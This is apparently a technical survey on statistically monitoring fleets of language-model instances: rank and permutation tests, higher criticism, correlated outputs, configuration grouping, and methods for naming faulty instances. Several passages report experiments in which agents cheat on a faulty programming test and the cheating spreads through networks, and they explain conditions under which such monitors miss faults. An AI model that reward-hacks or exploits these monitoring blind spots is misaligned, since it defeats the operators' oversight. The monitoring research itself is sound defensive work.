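The simplest way to use the rank test on a fleet is to send the same probe prompts to every instance. For 2,000 instances and 50 prompts, this takes 100,000 answers per monitoring window. Each prompt gets its own column, and each answer should come from a fresh conversation with its own random seed, so that one odd reply does not influence the next.

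This design can need far fewer answers than sending different random prompts to each instance. Random prompts would keep the pooled test valid, but the differences between prompts would add noise to every average. In the opening example, where prompts account for three quarters of the variance, an instance would need 200 random prompts for the pooled test to match about 52 shared prompts with ranks. (This assumes normal scores and a fault that raises the score equally on every prompt.)

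An operator can change the prompts from one window to the next to cover more kinds of fault. The critical values stay the same as long as the numbers of prompts and instances do. The operator can also mix kinds of score, ranking some columns by surprisal and others by a judge's rating. But one answer shouldn't supply several columns, such as length, tool calls and cost, because a long answer may also have more tool calls and a higher cost, so the columns would not be independent.

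### Matching natural traffic

Customers don't send the same request to every instance, so an operator using natural traffic has to group similar requests into blocks, such as short Python questions from new users. Each block becomes a column, with one request per instance. The requests within a block still differ, but if the system assigned them to instances at random, the scores of healthy instances are exchangeable within the block, so their ranks are in random order. Narrower blocks remove more of the variation between requests.

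Sticky routing breaks this scheme because one customer can supply most of an instance's traffic. If that customer asks unusually hard questions, the instance will rank high in block after block. A healthy instance that ranks higher in 60% of its comparisons for this reason would have a mean rank 4.9 standard errors too high over 200 blocks, and the operator would raise a false alarm. Matching by topic and length helps only if it captures what makes that customer's requests hard.

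The operator could also use the method of Zhu and colleagues to rank each answer against a reference copy's answers to the same prompt. The ranks would make instances with different customers comparable, and the operator could put them into the pooled test. But with 100 reference answers per prompt, 100,000 customer requests would require ten million extra answers. The shared-probe design needs no reference copy because it compares each instance with the other 1,999.

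Nobody seems to have tested any of these designs on a fleet of language models. The simulations used artificial scores with the same distribution in every column, and the tablet data had no customers. We therefore don't know how often healthy instances with different users would trigger the rank test, or how narrow the blocks would have to be to prevent these false alarms. An operator could find out by assigning customers in the usual way to instances known to be healthy and counting the alarms.

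## Correlated outputs, benign differences and faults the whole fleet shares

Serving different customers is only one reason the scores of healthy instances may not be exchangeable. Stoepker and colleagues warn that permutation calibration "critically depends" on the scores being independent when nothing is wrong. Scores from language models often aren't independent, and even correctly configured servers can behave slightly differently.

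### Outputs from the same session

Ten answers in one conversation share a user, a topic and the text so far, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Suppose an instance's $t$ scores come in independent sessions of $m$ scores each. Every score has standard deviation $\sigma$, and two scores from the same session have correlation $\rho$. Each score is then correlated with $m-1$ others, and the variance of the instance's average is

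$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{t}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

Shuffling scatters each session across the whole fleet, so the averages of shuffled rows have a variance of only about $\sigma^2/t$. The real averages look too spread out by comparison, so the operator gets false alarms.

The effect can be large. Miller (2024) measured it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in groups. One test, MGSM, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The standard error that allows for this grouping was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between results on versions of the same problem. On the other two tests the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05.

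Suppose 2,000 healthy instances each have 20 sessions of ten outputs, with the same correlation as in MGSM. If the instance averages are normally distributed, about 110 instances will lie more than 3 shuffled standard errors above the mean. The shuffled tables will have about 2.7 such instances on average, so the excess is about 66 standard deviations and a false alarm is practically certain.

Repeating tasks has the same effect if different instances work on different tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues had agents attempt each question many times, usually 64, and measured the correlation between attempts at the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. At a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks give about as much information as 36 independent scores. An operator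 who can run 200 attempts should therefore run each on a different task.

Misbehaviour can also persist within a session. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When they moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no such cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the increase therefore depended on continuing the same conversation.

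Ordinary chat has milder versions of the problem. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measures how much assistants mirror their users, using three answers per conversation. Adjusting for correlation within conversations increased the standard errors of most of the mirroring estimates.

### Shuffling sessions instead of outputs

The simplest remedy is to pick one output at random from each session. In the example with 20 sessions, this leaves 20 independent scores per instance. It's usually better to average each session and shuffle the averages, because the instance's overall average is then as precise as an average of about 57 independent scores. If the same user opens several sessions on an instance, the operator should average over all of that user's sessions.

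Averaging the outputs that share a memory fails when an agent's memory lasts for the whole monitoring window, because it leaves only one score per instance, which is too few for the permutation test. Yet even a tiny correlation between every pair of outputs matters. With 200 outputs and a correlation of 0.01, the variance of an instance's average is triple what it would be if the outputs were independent, and about 83 of 2,000 healthy instances lie more than 3 shuffled standard errors above the mean. The operator could send probes to fresh copies without the memory, though these won't reveal a fault that the memory causes.

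### The Dutch Covid-19 data

An operator can also model the correlation and test what the model leaves unexplained. Stoepker and colleagues did this with the Covid-19 data on daily new cases per 100,000 people in 355 Dutch municipalities from March 13 to August 10, 2020. After removing the obvious outliers, they tested every window of five consecutive days.

A municipality with many cases on Monday tends to have many on Tuesday. In each window the researchers therefore fitted the model

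$$X_{ij} - \mu = a\left(X_{i,j-1} - \mu\right) + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

with the same $\mu$ and $a$ for every municipality. They then ran the permutation test on the residuals, which are the estimates of $\varepsilon_{ij}$, the part of each day's figure that the previous day's figure doesn't predict.

At the 5% level, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 113 of 146 windows on the raw data and in 43 on the residuals. If there had been no outbreaks and the assumptions had held, it would have rejected the null in about seven windows on average.

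The estimated correlation between one day and the next was modest, with a median $a$ of 0.22 and three quarters of the values below 0.3. But at $a = 0.22$, the standard error of a five-day average is about 20% larger than the estimate from shuffling. If the averages are normally distributed, the expected number of healthy municipalities more than 3 shuffled standard errors above the mean is about 2.1 instead of 0.5.

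The other 70 rejections were not necessarily false alarms, because nobody knows which windows contained real local outbreaks. The windows also overlap, so their results are not independent. The model can also remove part of a real anomaly. If a fault raises every score by $\delta$, it raises the residuals by only $(1-a)\delta$. Municipalities whose cases stay high all week also push up the estimate of $a$, which shrinks their residuals further.

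An operator could fit a similar model to successive outputs in a session, but the test would no longer be exact because its validity would depend on the model being right. I would be wary of this when there are enough sessions to shuffle session averages instead.

### Instances that share noise

Correlation between instances causes a different problem. Suppose 2,000 replicas run on 100 physical machines, 20 on each. In the extreme case, all the replicas on a machine have the same average score, perhaps because a busy machine makes them all time out equally often.

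Each replica's average still has the usual distribution, so on average about 2.7 healthy replicas lie more than 3 standard errors above the mean. But they now cross that threshold in groups of 20. At least one machine is above it in about 13% of healthy windows, and the higher criticism (HC) score is then at least 10.5. A score that high causes a false alarm at the 5% level, and other thresholds can cause more false alarms.

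Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence*, worked out a general version for normal data in which nearby values are correlated. If the correlation extends only a short way, it has no first-order effect on HC. If it extends over about $n^\kappa$ neighbours, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, HC behaves as though the data came in blocks of that size with one independent value per block:

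$$\text{effective number of instances} \approx n^{1-\kappa}, \qquad \text{critical value} \approx n^{\kappa/2},$$

ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Blocks of 20 in a fleet of 2,000 correspond to $\kappa \approx 0.39$. The fleet then counts as about 100 instances, and HC has to be roughly 4.5 times as high to justify an alarm. In simulations with $\kappa = 0.2$, the average HC score divided by $n^{\kappa/2}$ fell only from 1.03 to 0.78 as $n$ rose from about a thousand to about a million, so the formula gives a fair idea of the scale.

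The maximum test is more robust than HC, since it becomes too cautious rather than raising too many alarms. In the example with 100 machines, it has only 100 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 2,000, so a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 0.3%.

Shared noise can even help if the operator knows where it comes from. Suppose two replicas on one machine have averages with a correlation of 0.9, and one replica has a fault that raises its average by 1 standard error. Subtracting one average from the other cancels most of the noise, so the fault shifts the difference by 2.2 of its own standard errors. In *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009), Hall and Jin developed a version of HC that exploits correlation in this way. They showed that independent noise is the hardest case for the best available test. But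 their method mostly assumes that the operator knows the correlations. Donoho and Jin say it succeeds when correlations fall off quickly enough with distance, a condition that makes more sense for a time series than for a fleet.

The theory for ordinary HC is also incomplete. In 2025, Qiu called HC's large-sample behaviour under dependence "largely an open question" and derived its limiting distribution for correlated normal data whose dependence weakens with distance along a sequence. None of these results covers the permutation test.

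A practical remedy is to shuffle scores only among replicas on the same machine, using scores collected at the same time. Noise shared by the whole machine then doesn't affect the comparison. But the test also misses faults that affect every replica on a machine, so the operator needs a second test with one row per machine.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

Agents that work together can also copy each other's faults. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem over five rounds and could see its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

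Among the other 191 agents in each network, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12%.

Copying took the cheating out of the sparse range for which HC is designed. In a fleet of 256, a fault counts as sparse only if it affects fewer than about 16 instances, the square root of the fleet size. Including the planted cheater, the average network went from one cheater to about 22 after a single round of copying, and then to about 58.

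Suppose a monitor's scores are so noisy that cheating raises an agent's average by only 1 standard error. No test could detect the one original cheater. With 58 cheaters, the network's average is 3.6 of its own standard errors above the healthy level, which an operator who knew that level would notice. But the permutation test would usually miss the problem, because the shuffled tables contain so many cheaters' scores that the test's average excess is only about 1.3 standard deviations even at its best threshold.

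Cheating didn't always spread. All the agents in the networks used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and none cheated on their second problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. An operator can't assume its own agents will behave like either model.

Catching the first cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected almost all cheats but left them in the shared record, 59 of 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

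An operator can keep a healthy group for comparison by giving each team its own record and making each team a row in the table. A team where cheating has spread can then stand out from the others. Testing after the first round also helps, because there has been little time for copying. Contagion doesn't cause false alarms by itself, since a healthy fleet has no misbehaviour to copy, but harmless habits might also spread and make one team look odd.

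### Healthy instances that differ

Large fleets rarely satisfy the null hypothesis exactly, because healthy instances run on different chips and software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much software alone can affect results. They ran five open-weight models on five inference engines (programs that load a model and generate its answers) and compared the results with a reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts, settings and graphics chip the same.

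The largest gap was on GSM8K, a test of school maths. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on the reference implementation but 61.9% on the Ollama engine, and their answers differed on 27% of the questions. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points across the engines.

Much of the maths gap came from hidden defaults in Ollama, which penalised repetition and added an extra marker at the start of the prompt. Turning off the penalty raised the model's score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. An operator would probably want to catch settings like these, even though nobody chose them maliciously and the servers were working as designed.

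Other differences come from rounding. Engines add numbers in different orders and handle ties between tokens differently, and a tiny change can flip one token and alter everything after it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the code for the attention operation altered the text on 39 to 55% of prompts within a single engine.

Outputs can differ in text without differing in quality, however. On GSM8K, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored within 0.09 points of the same result on every engine. Some of the larger gaps also come from only a few answers. On the science test GPQA, a change in how one engine broke ties moved a score by 3.5 points, which is a net change of seven answers on a 198-question test.

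### Why long streams reject exact equality

Even a trivial difference between healthy instances will eventually trigger an alarm. If two groups' mean scores differ by $\delta$ standard deviations of a single score, their averages over $t$ scores differ by

$$\delta\sqrt{t}\ \text{ standard errors},$$

which grows without limit as the streams get longer.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.15% on GSM8K with the llama.cpp engine and 84.53% with the LMDeploy engine. Suppose a fleet of 2,000 instances is split evenly between the two engines, every instance answers different questions of this kind, and a wrong answer scores 1. If the gap of 0.38 points is real, $\delta$ is about 0.01. With 200 answers per instance, the groups differ by 0.15 standard errors, and the test behaves almost as if they were identical. With 10,000 answers per instance, they differ by about 1 standard error. About 75 instances would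 lie more than 2 standard errors above the pooled mean, compared with 46 in the shuffled tables. That excess is 4.5 standard deviations, so the operator would probably get an alarm.

The alarm is technically correct, because the distributions do differ, but a gap of 0.38 points is useless to someone looking for broken servers. The operator needs a composite null hypothesis, like the one API-TAIL uses to allow for legitimate configurations.

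Collecting only as many scores as the test needs is a partial remedy. With 200 scores per instance, a fault of 0.2 standard deviations shifts an average by 2.8 standard errors, while a benign difference of 0.01 standard deviations is too small to detect. This works only when harmful faults are much larger than benign differences. A configuration that looks legitimate, such as Ollama's hidden defaults, can shift scores more than many real faults would.

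### Shuffling within configuration groups

A better remedy for known differences is to group instances that have the same chip, engine, software version and settings. The operator subtracts each group's mean from its scores and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that the same thresholds work for every group. The operator then shuffles scores only within groups and computes HC for the whole fleet as before. Shuffling within a group doesn't change its mean or standard deviation, so the test is still exact if healthy instances in the same group are exchangeable.

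The operator has to know each instance's configuration at the time of each output, and must not choose the groups based on which instances score high. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers attach a system fingerprint to every response so that users can track changes in the software. An operator can log the same information internally. Without this log, a server that restarts with a new engine halfway through a window may end up in the wrong group.

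Some differences will remain. Engines often process several requests in one batch, and Pape and colleagues found small changes in scores when they raised the batch size from one to four. A busy replica may therefore differ slightly from an idle one with the same configuration.

Grouping also hides faults that affect a whole configuration. If $k$ of the $g$ instances in a group are faulty and each has its average raised by $\Delta$, the group's mean rises too, and each faulty instance stands out by only

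$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{g}\right)\Delta.$$

If five out of 20 instances in a group are faulty, a quarter of the shift disappears, and if all 20 are faulty, all of it does. An instance with a unique configuration can never look anomalous, because it has no peers. Very narrow groups are therefore dangerous, especially because faults often come from a particular chip or software version. If the misconfiguration of August 2025 had affected every server with Google's chips equally, a test that grouped servers by chip would have missed it.

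The operator should therefore also compare the groups with each other. HC is unnecessary when there are only a few groups. Engineers can look at the differences in group means and decide how large a gap to accept before investigating.

### Faults in every instance

Peer comparison can't detect a fault that every instance shares, however much data the operator collects. For such faults, an operator can keep a frozen reference copy, with the same weights, software, settings and hardware as the fleet had when it was known to work well. The operator sends the same kinds of prompts to both and compares the fleet's average with the reference's. If the fleet supplies $nt$ independent scores and the reference supplies $u$, the standard error of the difference is

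$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{nt} + \frac{1}{u}}.$$

With 2,000 instances, 200 scores from each and 200 from the reference, the difference between the fleet's mean score and the reference's has a standard error of 0.071 standard deviations of a single score. Almost all of that error comes from the small number of reference scores, and raising that number to 10,000 reduces the standard error to 0.010. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question. If two copies' scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

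A frozen reference copy goes out of date with each planned update. The fleet should then differ from it, and the operator has to decide whether the difference is the intended one. If the operator replaces the reference after each update, any fault introduced by the update becomes part of the new reference. Slow deterioration can also go unnoticed if each new reference is only slightly worse than the last.

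A reference that runs on the current compiler will share the fleet's compiler bugs. A reference frozen on old software and old chips avoids this, but it will also differ from the fleet for benign reasons of the kind Pape and colleagues measured. Running both copies would help an operator separate compiler bugs from benign differences, at extra cost.

An isolated reference also can't show what happens when agents work together. In Vaid's first experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. If an operator tests both the fleet and the reference with isolated probes, the two groups may look equally healthy even though the fleet cheats in its real work. The reference agents would need a comparable team and shared record.

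A model from a different company, used as the reference or judge, may accept the same wrong answer that the whole fleet gives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make substantially correlated mistakes, and that the correlation is higher for more accurate models. Tasks with answers that people or programs have checked are a safer standard, though they cover only part of what users ask for.

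### Errors and remedies

| Failure | Direction of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs share a session, user or task | False alarms | Keep one output per session, shuffle session averages, or test residuals |
| Outputs share a memory for the whole window | False alarms | Probe fresh copies without the memory |
| Instances on one machine share noise | False alarms from HC; missed faults with the maximum test | Shuffle within machines, and test machines separately |
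| Misbehaviour spreads between agents | Missed faults | Keep teams' records separate, test early, and compare teams |
| Healthy configurations differ | Alarms about harmless differences, especially with long streams | Shuffle within configuration groups, and limit the number of scores |
| A fault affects a whole configuration group | Missed faults if scores move only within groups | Compare group means |
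| A fault affects every instance | Missed faults | Compare with a frozen reference copy and use tasks with checked answers |

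## From an alarm to the names of the faulty instances

An alarm from higher criticism (HC) means that a healthy fleet would rarely produce such a table of scores. It doesn't identify the faulty instances, because HC has the same value whatever the order of the table's rows. In a fleet of 2,000, any of the $2^{2000}-1$ nonempty sets of instances could be the faulty ones. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, give the example of an internet provider monitoring its servers. Identifying which servers have an abnormal surge or blackout takes much stronger evidence than detecting that at least one does.

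### How much stronger the fault has to be

Take a fleet of 2,000 with 12 faulty instances, so that $\beta$ is 0.67. In theory, the shift of a faulty instance's average has to exceed these values:

| Goal | Condition | Shift (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | $r > \beta - \tfrac12$ | 1.62 |
| Name most of the faulty instances, with few errors | $r > \beta$ | 3.20 |
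| Name every faulty instance and no healthy one | $r > (1+\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ | 6.13 |

The condition $r > \beta$ comes from comparing the numbers of healthy and faulty instances that pass the threshold. To catch most of the $n^{1-\beta}$ faulty instances, the operator has to set the threshold slightly below their typical average. About $n^{1-r}$ healthy instances will also pass it, and they are a small minority of those named only if $r > \beta$.

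A perfect list requires the lowest faulty average to be above the highest healthy one. The highest healthy average is near $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard errors, and the lowest faulty one is about $\sqrt{2\ln s}$ below the shift. The shift therefore has to exceed $\sqrt{2\ln n} + \sqrt{2\ln s}$ standard errors.

Statisticians have proved both conditions in the limit of large fleets. Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Rates and Tradeoffs in Multiple Testing*, report a result by Arias-Castro and Chen, who added the share of named instances that are healthy to the share of faulty instances that go unnamed. If $r$ is below $\beta$, the expected sum approaches 1 for every procedure. If $r$ is above $\beta$, it approaches zero under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Gao and Stoev proved that a Bonferroni threshold succeeds above the boundary for perfect lists, however the errors depend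 on each other. Below that boundary, no threshold works for a large class of dependence patterns, including independence. *Variable selection, monotone likelihood ratio and group sparsity* (2021) gives matching formulas for both conditions.

An operator may want to catch every faulty instance but tolerate naming a few healthy ones. *Phase Transitions in Genome-wide Association Studies and Categorical Variable Screenings* (2019) gives the boundary for this goal as $(\sqrt\beta + \sqrt{1-\beta})^2$, for chi-squared statistics. For this fleet, the boundary is 5.43 standard errors, so most of the difficulty in producing a perfect list comes from catching the last few faulty instances.

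A fault's shift grows only with the square root of the number of scores. An operator with just enough data to detect a fault would therefore need about four times as much data to name most of the faulty instances, and 14 times as much to name them all.

In a real fleet, even these shifts leave errors. Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, worked out the smallest achievable number of errors for fleets of any size, for rules that judge each instance by its own average. With a shift of $\mu$ standard errors, the best threshold is

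$$\frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\left(\frac ns - 1\right).$$

For 12 faulty instances out of 2,000, it gives these results on average:

| Shift | Best threshold | Faulty instances missed | Healthy instances named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 3.96 | 11.9 | 0.07 |
| 3.20 | 3.20 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.52 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6.13 | 3.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At the detection boundary, the best list of suspected faulty instances is nearly always empty. At a signal strength of 3.20, where naming the faulty instances is supposed to become possible, the list still misses half of them. At 6.13, it contains at least one error about 22% of the time.

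A larger fleet would barely help, and collecting more outputs from each instance is far more effective. For tails like a bell curve's, Rabinovich and colleagues' result on how fast the errors shrink above the boundary works out to roughly $n^{-(r-\beta)^2/(4r)}$. With $\beta$ at 0.67 and $r$ at 0.9, the fleet would have to be about $10^{21}$ times as large to halve the errors.

### A p-value for each instance

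Stoepker and colleagues suggest calculating a permutation p-value for each stream and then correcting for the number of streams. Their printed formula counts the shuffles in which a stream's average is at most as high as the real one, so it gives small p-values to unusually low averages. To find unusually high averages, an operator has to reverse the inequality and count the shuffles in which the average is at least as high as the real one.

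A shuffle treats all rows alike, so every row of every shuffled table can serve as a comparison. If $X^0$ is the real table and $X^1,\dots,X^B$ are the shuffled ones, the p-value of instance $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n(B+1)}\sum_{b=0}^{B} \#\left\{k : Y_k(X^b) \ge Y_i(X^0)\right\}.$$

Using all the rows means far fewer shuffles are needed. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level names an instance only if its p-value is at most 0.05/2,000, or 1 in 40,000. With one comparison row per shuffle, that would take at least 39,999 shuffles. With all 2,000 rows, 19 shuffles would be enough in principle, and 999 shuffles give two million averages to compare with.

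These p-values remain valid for the healthy instances when others are faulty, provided that faulty scores tend to be higher. If each faulty score were replaced with a healthy one that is no higher, the whole table would be healthy and the p-values would be valid. Putting the faulty scores back can only raise the averages that a healthy instance is compared with, and so can only raise its p-value. The Bonferroni correction therefore keeps the chance of naming any healthy instance at 5% or less.

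The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrongly named instances among all those named. The operator sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{n}\,q,$$

and names the $k$ instances with the smallest p-values. At a $q$ of 10%, about one name in ten may be wrong. The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) version first divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, which is 8.2 for 2,000 instances, so its 10% is equivalent to 1.2% in the BH procedure.

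This table gives the approximate number of faulty instances that each method would name out of 12, if averages are normal:

| Shift | Bonferroni, 5% | BH, 10% | BY, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 10.6 |

The BY version exists because p-values can depend on one another. Bonferroni works under any dependence, but the proof for BH requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Permutation p-values are neither, because they all come from the same set of scores, and a high score in one row can't also be in another. In *The Randomized BH*, Deng and Fu (2026) analyse a related class of p-values for which negative dependence breaks exact FDR control. BY controls the FDR under any dependence, but Stoepker and colleagues note that it is conservative.

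For a large fleet, BH is probably fine in practice. With the pile of scores held fixed, the averages of two shuffled rows have a correlation of only $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.0005 for 2,000 instances. This small correlation doesn't prove that BH is safe, so an operator who needs a guarantee can use Bonferroni, which identifies more instances than BY when the shift is 3.

### The threshold where higher criticism peaks

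HC finds the threshold with the most surprising surplus of high averages, so the instances above that threshold are natural suspects. Donoho and Jin use this idea to choose which measurements to feed into a classifier. They take the smallest tenth of the p-values and find the position $i$ that maximises

$$\sqrt n\,\frac{i/n - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{(i/n)(1 - i/n)}}.$$

The denominator uses the observed fraction $i/n$ where ordinary HC uses the p-value, so one tiny p-value can no longer dominate. At $i = 1$ the score can't exceed about 1.

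On data from two types of lung cancer, the peak selected 182 of 12,533 genes, and a simple classifier using them labelled all 149 test samples correctly. On leukaemia data, the peak selected 54 of 3,571 genes, and the classifier made one error in 34 samples.

But a classifier can tolerate many useless genes, and the method doesn't limit them. According to Donoho and Jin, it typically selects more false features than other approaches, and when real effects are weak, the ideal selection for a classifier can consist almost entirely of false ones. In the fleet with 12 faulty instances, a shift of 3 standard errors would put the expected peak near a threshold of 3. About nine instances would be above it, six of them faulty. If the shift were 2, roughly three quarters of the selected instances would be healthy. The peak is therefore reasonable for choosing which instances to check further, but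 being selected isn't enough reason to shut down a server.

### Comparing with instances known to be good

Sometimes an operator has a set of instances that engineers have already checked. It can then calculate **conformal p-values**, which rank each new instance among the good ones. If the good instances have averages $X_1,\dots,X_m$ and the instance in question has average $Y_j$, its p-value is

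$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{i : X_i \ge Y_j\}}{m+1}.$$

A healthy instance is exchangeable with the good ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking.

The reference set has to be large because, with 500 good instances, no p-value can be below 1/501. In a fleet of 2,000, BH at 10% would then name no instances unless at least 40 had p-values that low. To name 12, the operator would need at least 1,666 good instances. A trusted copy can stand in for many separate servers by producing independent batches of outputs, but at 200 outputs per batch that is 333,200 extra outputs.

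All the new instances share one reference set, and this makes their p-values dependent. If the good instances happen to score low, every new instance will look suspicious. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, showed that this breaks Fisher's method of combining p-values. The correlation between any two healthy p-values is tiny, $1/(m+2)$, but it adds up over thousands of them. If there are $\gamma$ times as many new instances as good ones, the false-alarm rate of a test at level $\alpha$ approaches

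$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the usual normal threshold, 1.645 for the 5% level. With three times as many, the rate is 20.5% instead of 5%. For a fleet of 2,000 and 500 good instances, it is 23%.

BH still controls the FDR, because its proof allows this kind of positive dependence. An unlucky reference set produces many false names at once, but the FDR is the average share of false names on a list, so a list of 50 wrong names counts the same as a list whose only name is wrong.

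This guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn. An operator who draws an unlucky set and uses it for a month could wrongly name too many instances all month. Bates and colleagues therefore also developed adjusted p-values that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, are valid for the particular reference set in use. The adjustment can reduce power.

The conformal formula reduces each instance to one number. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) instead compares an instance's individual scores with those of a reference sample. The operator chooses a quantile, such as the median, and calculates the probability that a healthy instance's quantile would rank at least that high among the reference scores.

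Suppose the reference copy has ten scores and an instance has three, and the instance's median is higher than all ten reference scores. Then the two highest of the 13 scores both belong to the instance. There are 286 ways to choose three scores out of 13, and 11 of them include the top two, so the p-value is 11/286, or 0.038. An older approach picks one score at random from each instance and discards the rest, so its p-value could not be below 1/11.

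Lee and colleagues proved that their p-values also have the positive dependence that BH needs, so the FDR guarantee is exact for any sample size. In their simulations, the method was much more powerful than keeping one score per group. They used it to find groups of hepatitis C patients with large treatment effects, but it would also suit a fleet with a trusted copy of the model. For a fault that spoils only a few outputs, the operator should choose a high quantile, because the median would hardly move.

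### Naming instances when healthy scores are symmetric

An operator without known-good instances can use symmetry. Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, assume that healthy scores are symmetric around a known baseline, which can be set to zero. They split each instance's scores into two halves and calculate the sum and the difference of the two averages. For a healthy instance, the two have the same distribution, because flipping the signs of the scores in one half doesn't change their distribution. In a faulty instance, the fault raises the sum but cancels out of the difference.

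For example, a faulty instance with half-averages of 0.9 and 0.7 has a sum of 1.6 and a difference of 0.2. The differences across the whole fleet show how large the sums would be by chance, even though nobody knows which instances are healthy. The method controls the FDR in finite samples, even if the spread of healthy scores differs between instances.

The known baseline is the hardest requirement to meet. Paired differences from a trusted copy have a baseline of zero only if healthy instances and the copy score the same on average. If healthy instances differ from the copy for harmless reasons, the method may flag them as faulty.

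Rabinovich and colleagues describe a simpler rule of this kind, the Barber–Candès procedure. It uses the instances far below zero to estimate how many healthy ones are equally far above it, and names those above a threshold $u$ if

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : Y_i \le -u\}}{\#\{i : Y_i \ge u\}} \le q.$$

If 20 instances lie above the threshold and one lies below its mirror image, the estimated share of wrong names is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. In the limit, this rule also works whenever $r$ is above $\beta$. But because of the added 1 in the numerator, at a $q$ of 10% it must name at least ten instances or none. In a fleet with three faulty instances, it would name either none or mostly healthy ones.

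### Counting faulty instances without naming them

**Closed testing** can give an answer more specific than an alarm but less specific than a list of names, such as "at least eight instances are faulty". The operator tests whether each possible group of instances contains any fault. The minimum number of faulty instances is the size of the fleet minus the size of the largest group that passes as healthy.

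Suppose there are four instances, and the test finds a fault in the group of all four and in every group of three, but not in every pair. The operator can then conclude that at least two instances are faulty, though they may not be able to name either. The healthy instances form one of the groups, and the test wrongly finds a fault in that group with probability at most $\alpha$. If it finds none, the group has at most two members, because the test found a fault in every larger group.

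A fleet of 2,000 has far too many groups to test one by one, but many tests have shortcuts. If a test depends only on a group's size and the p-values in it, and lower p-values always count against the group, then the operator only has to check the group with the highest p-values for each size.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) combines this method with conformal scores. The paper tests the combination on simulated particle collisions from a physics competition, in sets of 10,000 events containing a few unusual ones. The resulting lower limits on the number of unusual events were much more informative than the number that BH could name individually. Closed testing can also use HC, but existing HC-based limits require independent p-values, and conformal p-values are not independent. Magnani and colleagues use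 rank tests that allow for the shared reference set.

A minimum count can be enough to act on. If at least eight servers are faulty and all 2,000 received an update that morning, an operator may prefer to reverse the update without finding out which servers are faulty.

### A second round of outputs

Stoepker and colleagues suggest gathering more data after an alarm to identify the anomalous streams. A fleet operator can do this easily because it can send more prompts to any instance. It can shortlist the suspicious instances, collect fresh outputs from those alone, and test again.

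Suppose each of 2,000 instances supplies 200 outputs, or 400,000 in all. Twelve instances are faulty, and the fault raises every score by 0.21 standard deviations, which is about 3 standard errors of an instance's average score. The operator shortlists every instance whose average is more than 2 standard errors above the mean. This gives about 55 instances on average, of which 10 are faulty. Each shortlisted instance then supplies 800 fresh outputs, or 44,000 in all. With 800 outputs per instance, the fault shifts the average by about 6 standard errors.

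The operator calculates permutation p-values by shuffling the fresh scores among the shortlisted instances, with a Bonferroni correction for 55 tests. The result depends on where the shortlist begins:

| Shortlist cut-off (standard errors) | Healthy shortlisted | Faulty shortlisted | Fresh outputs | Faulty instances named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 133 | 11.2 | 115,200 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 45 | 10.1 | 44,000 | 9.7 |
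| 2.5 | 12 | 8.3 | 16,800 | 6.4 |

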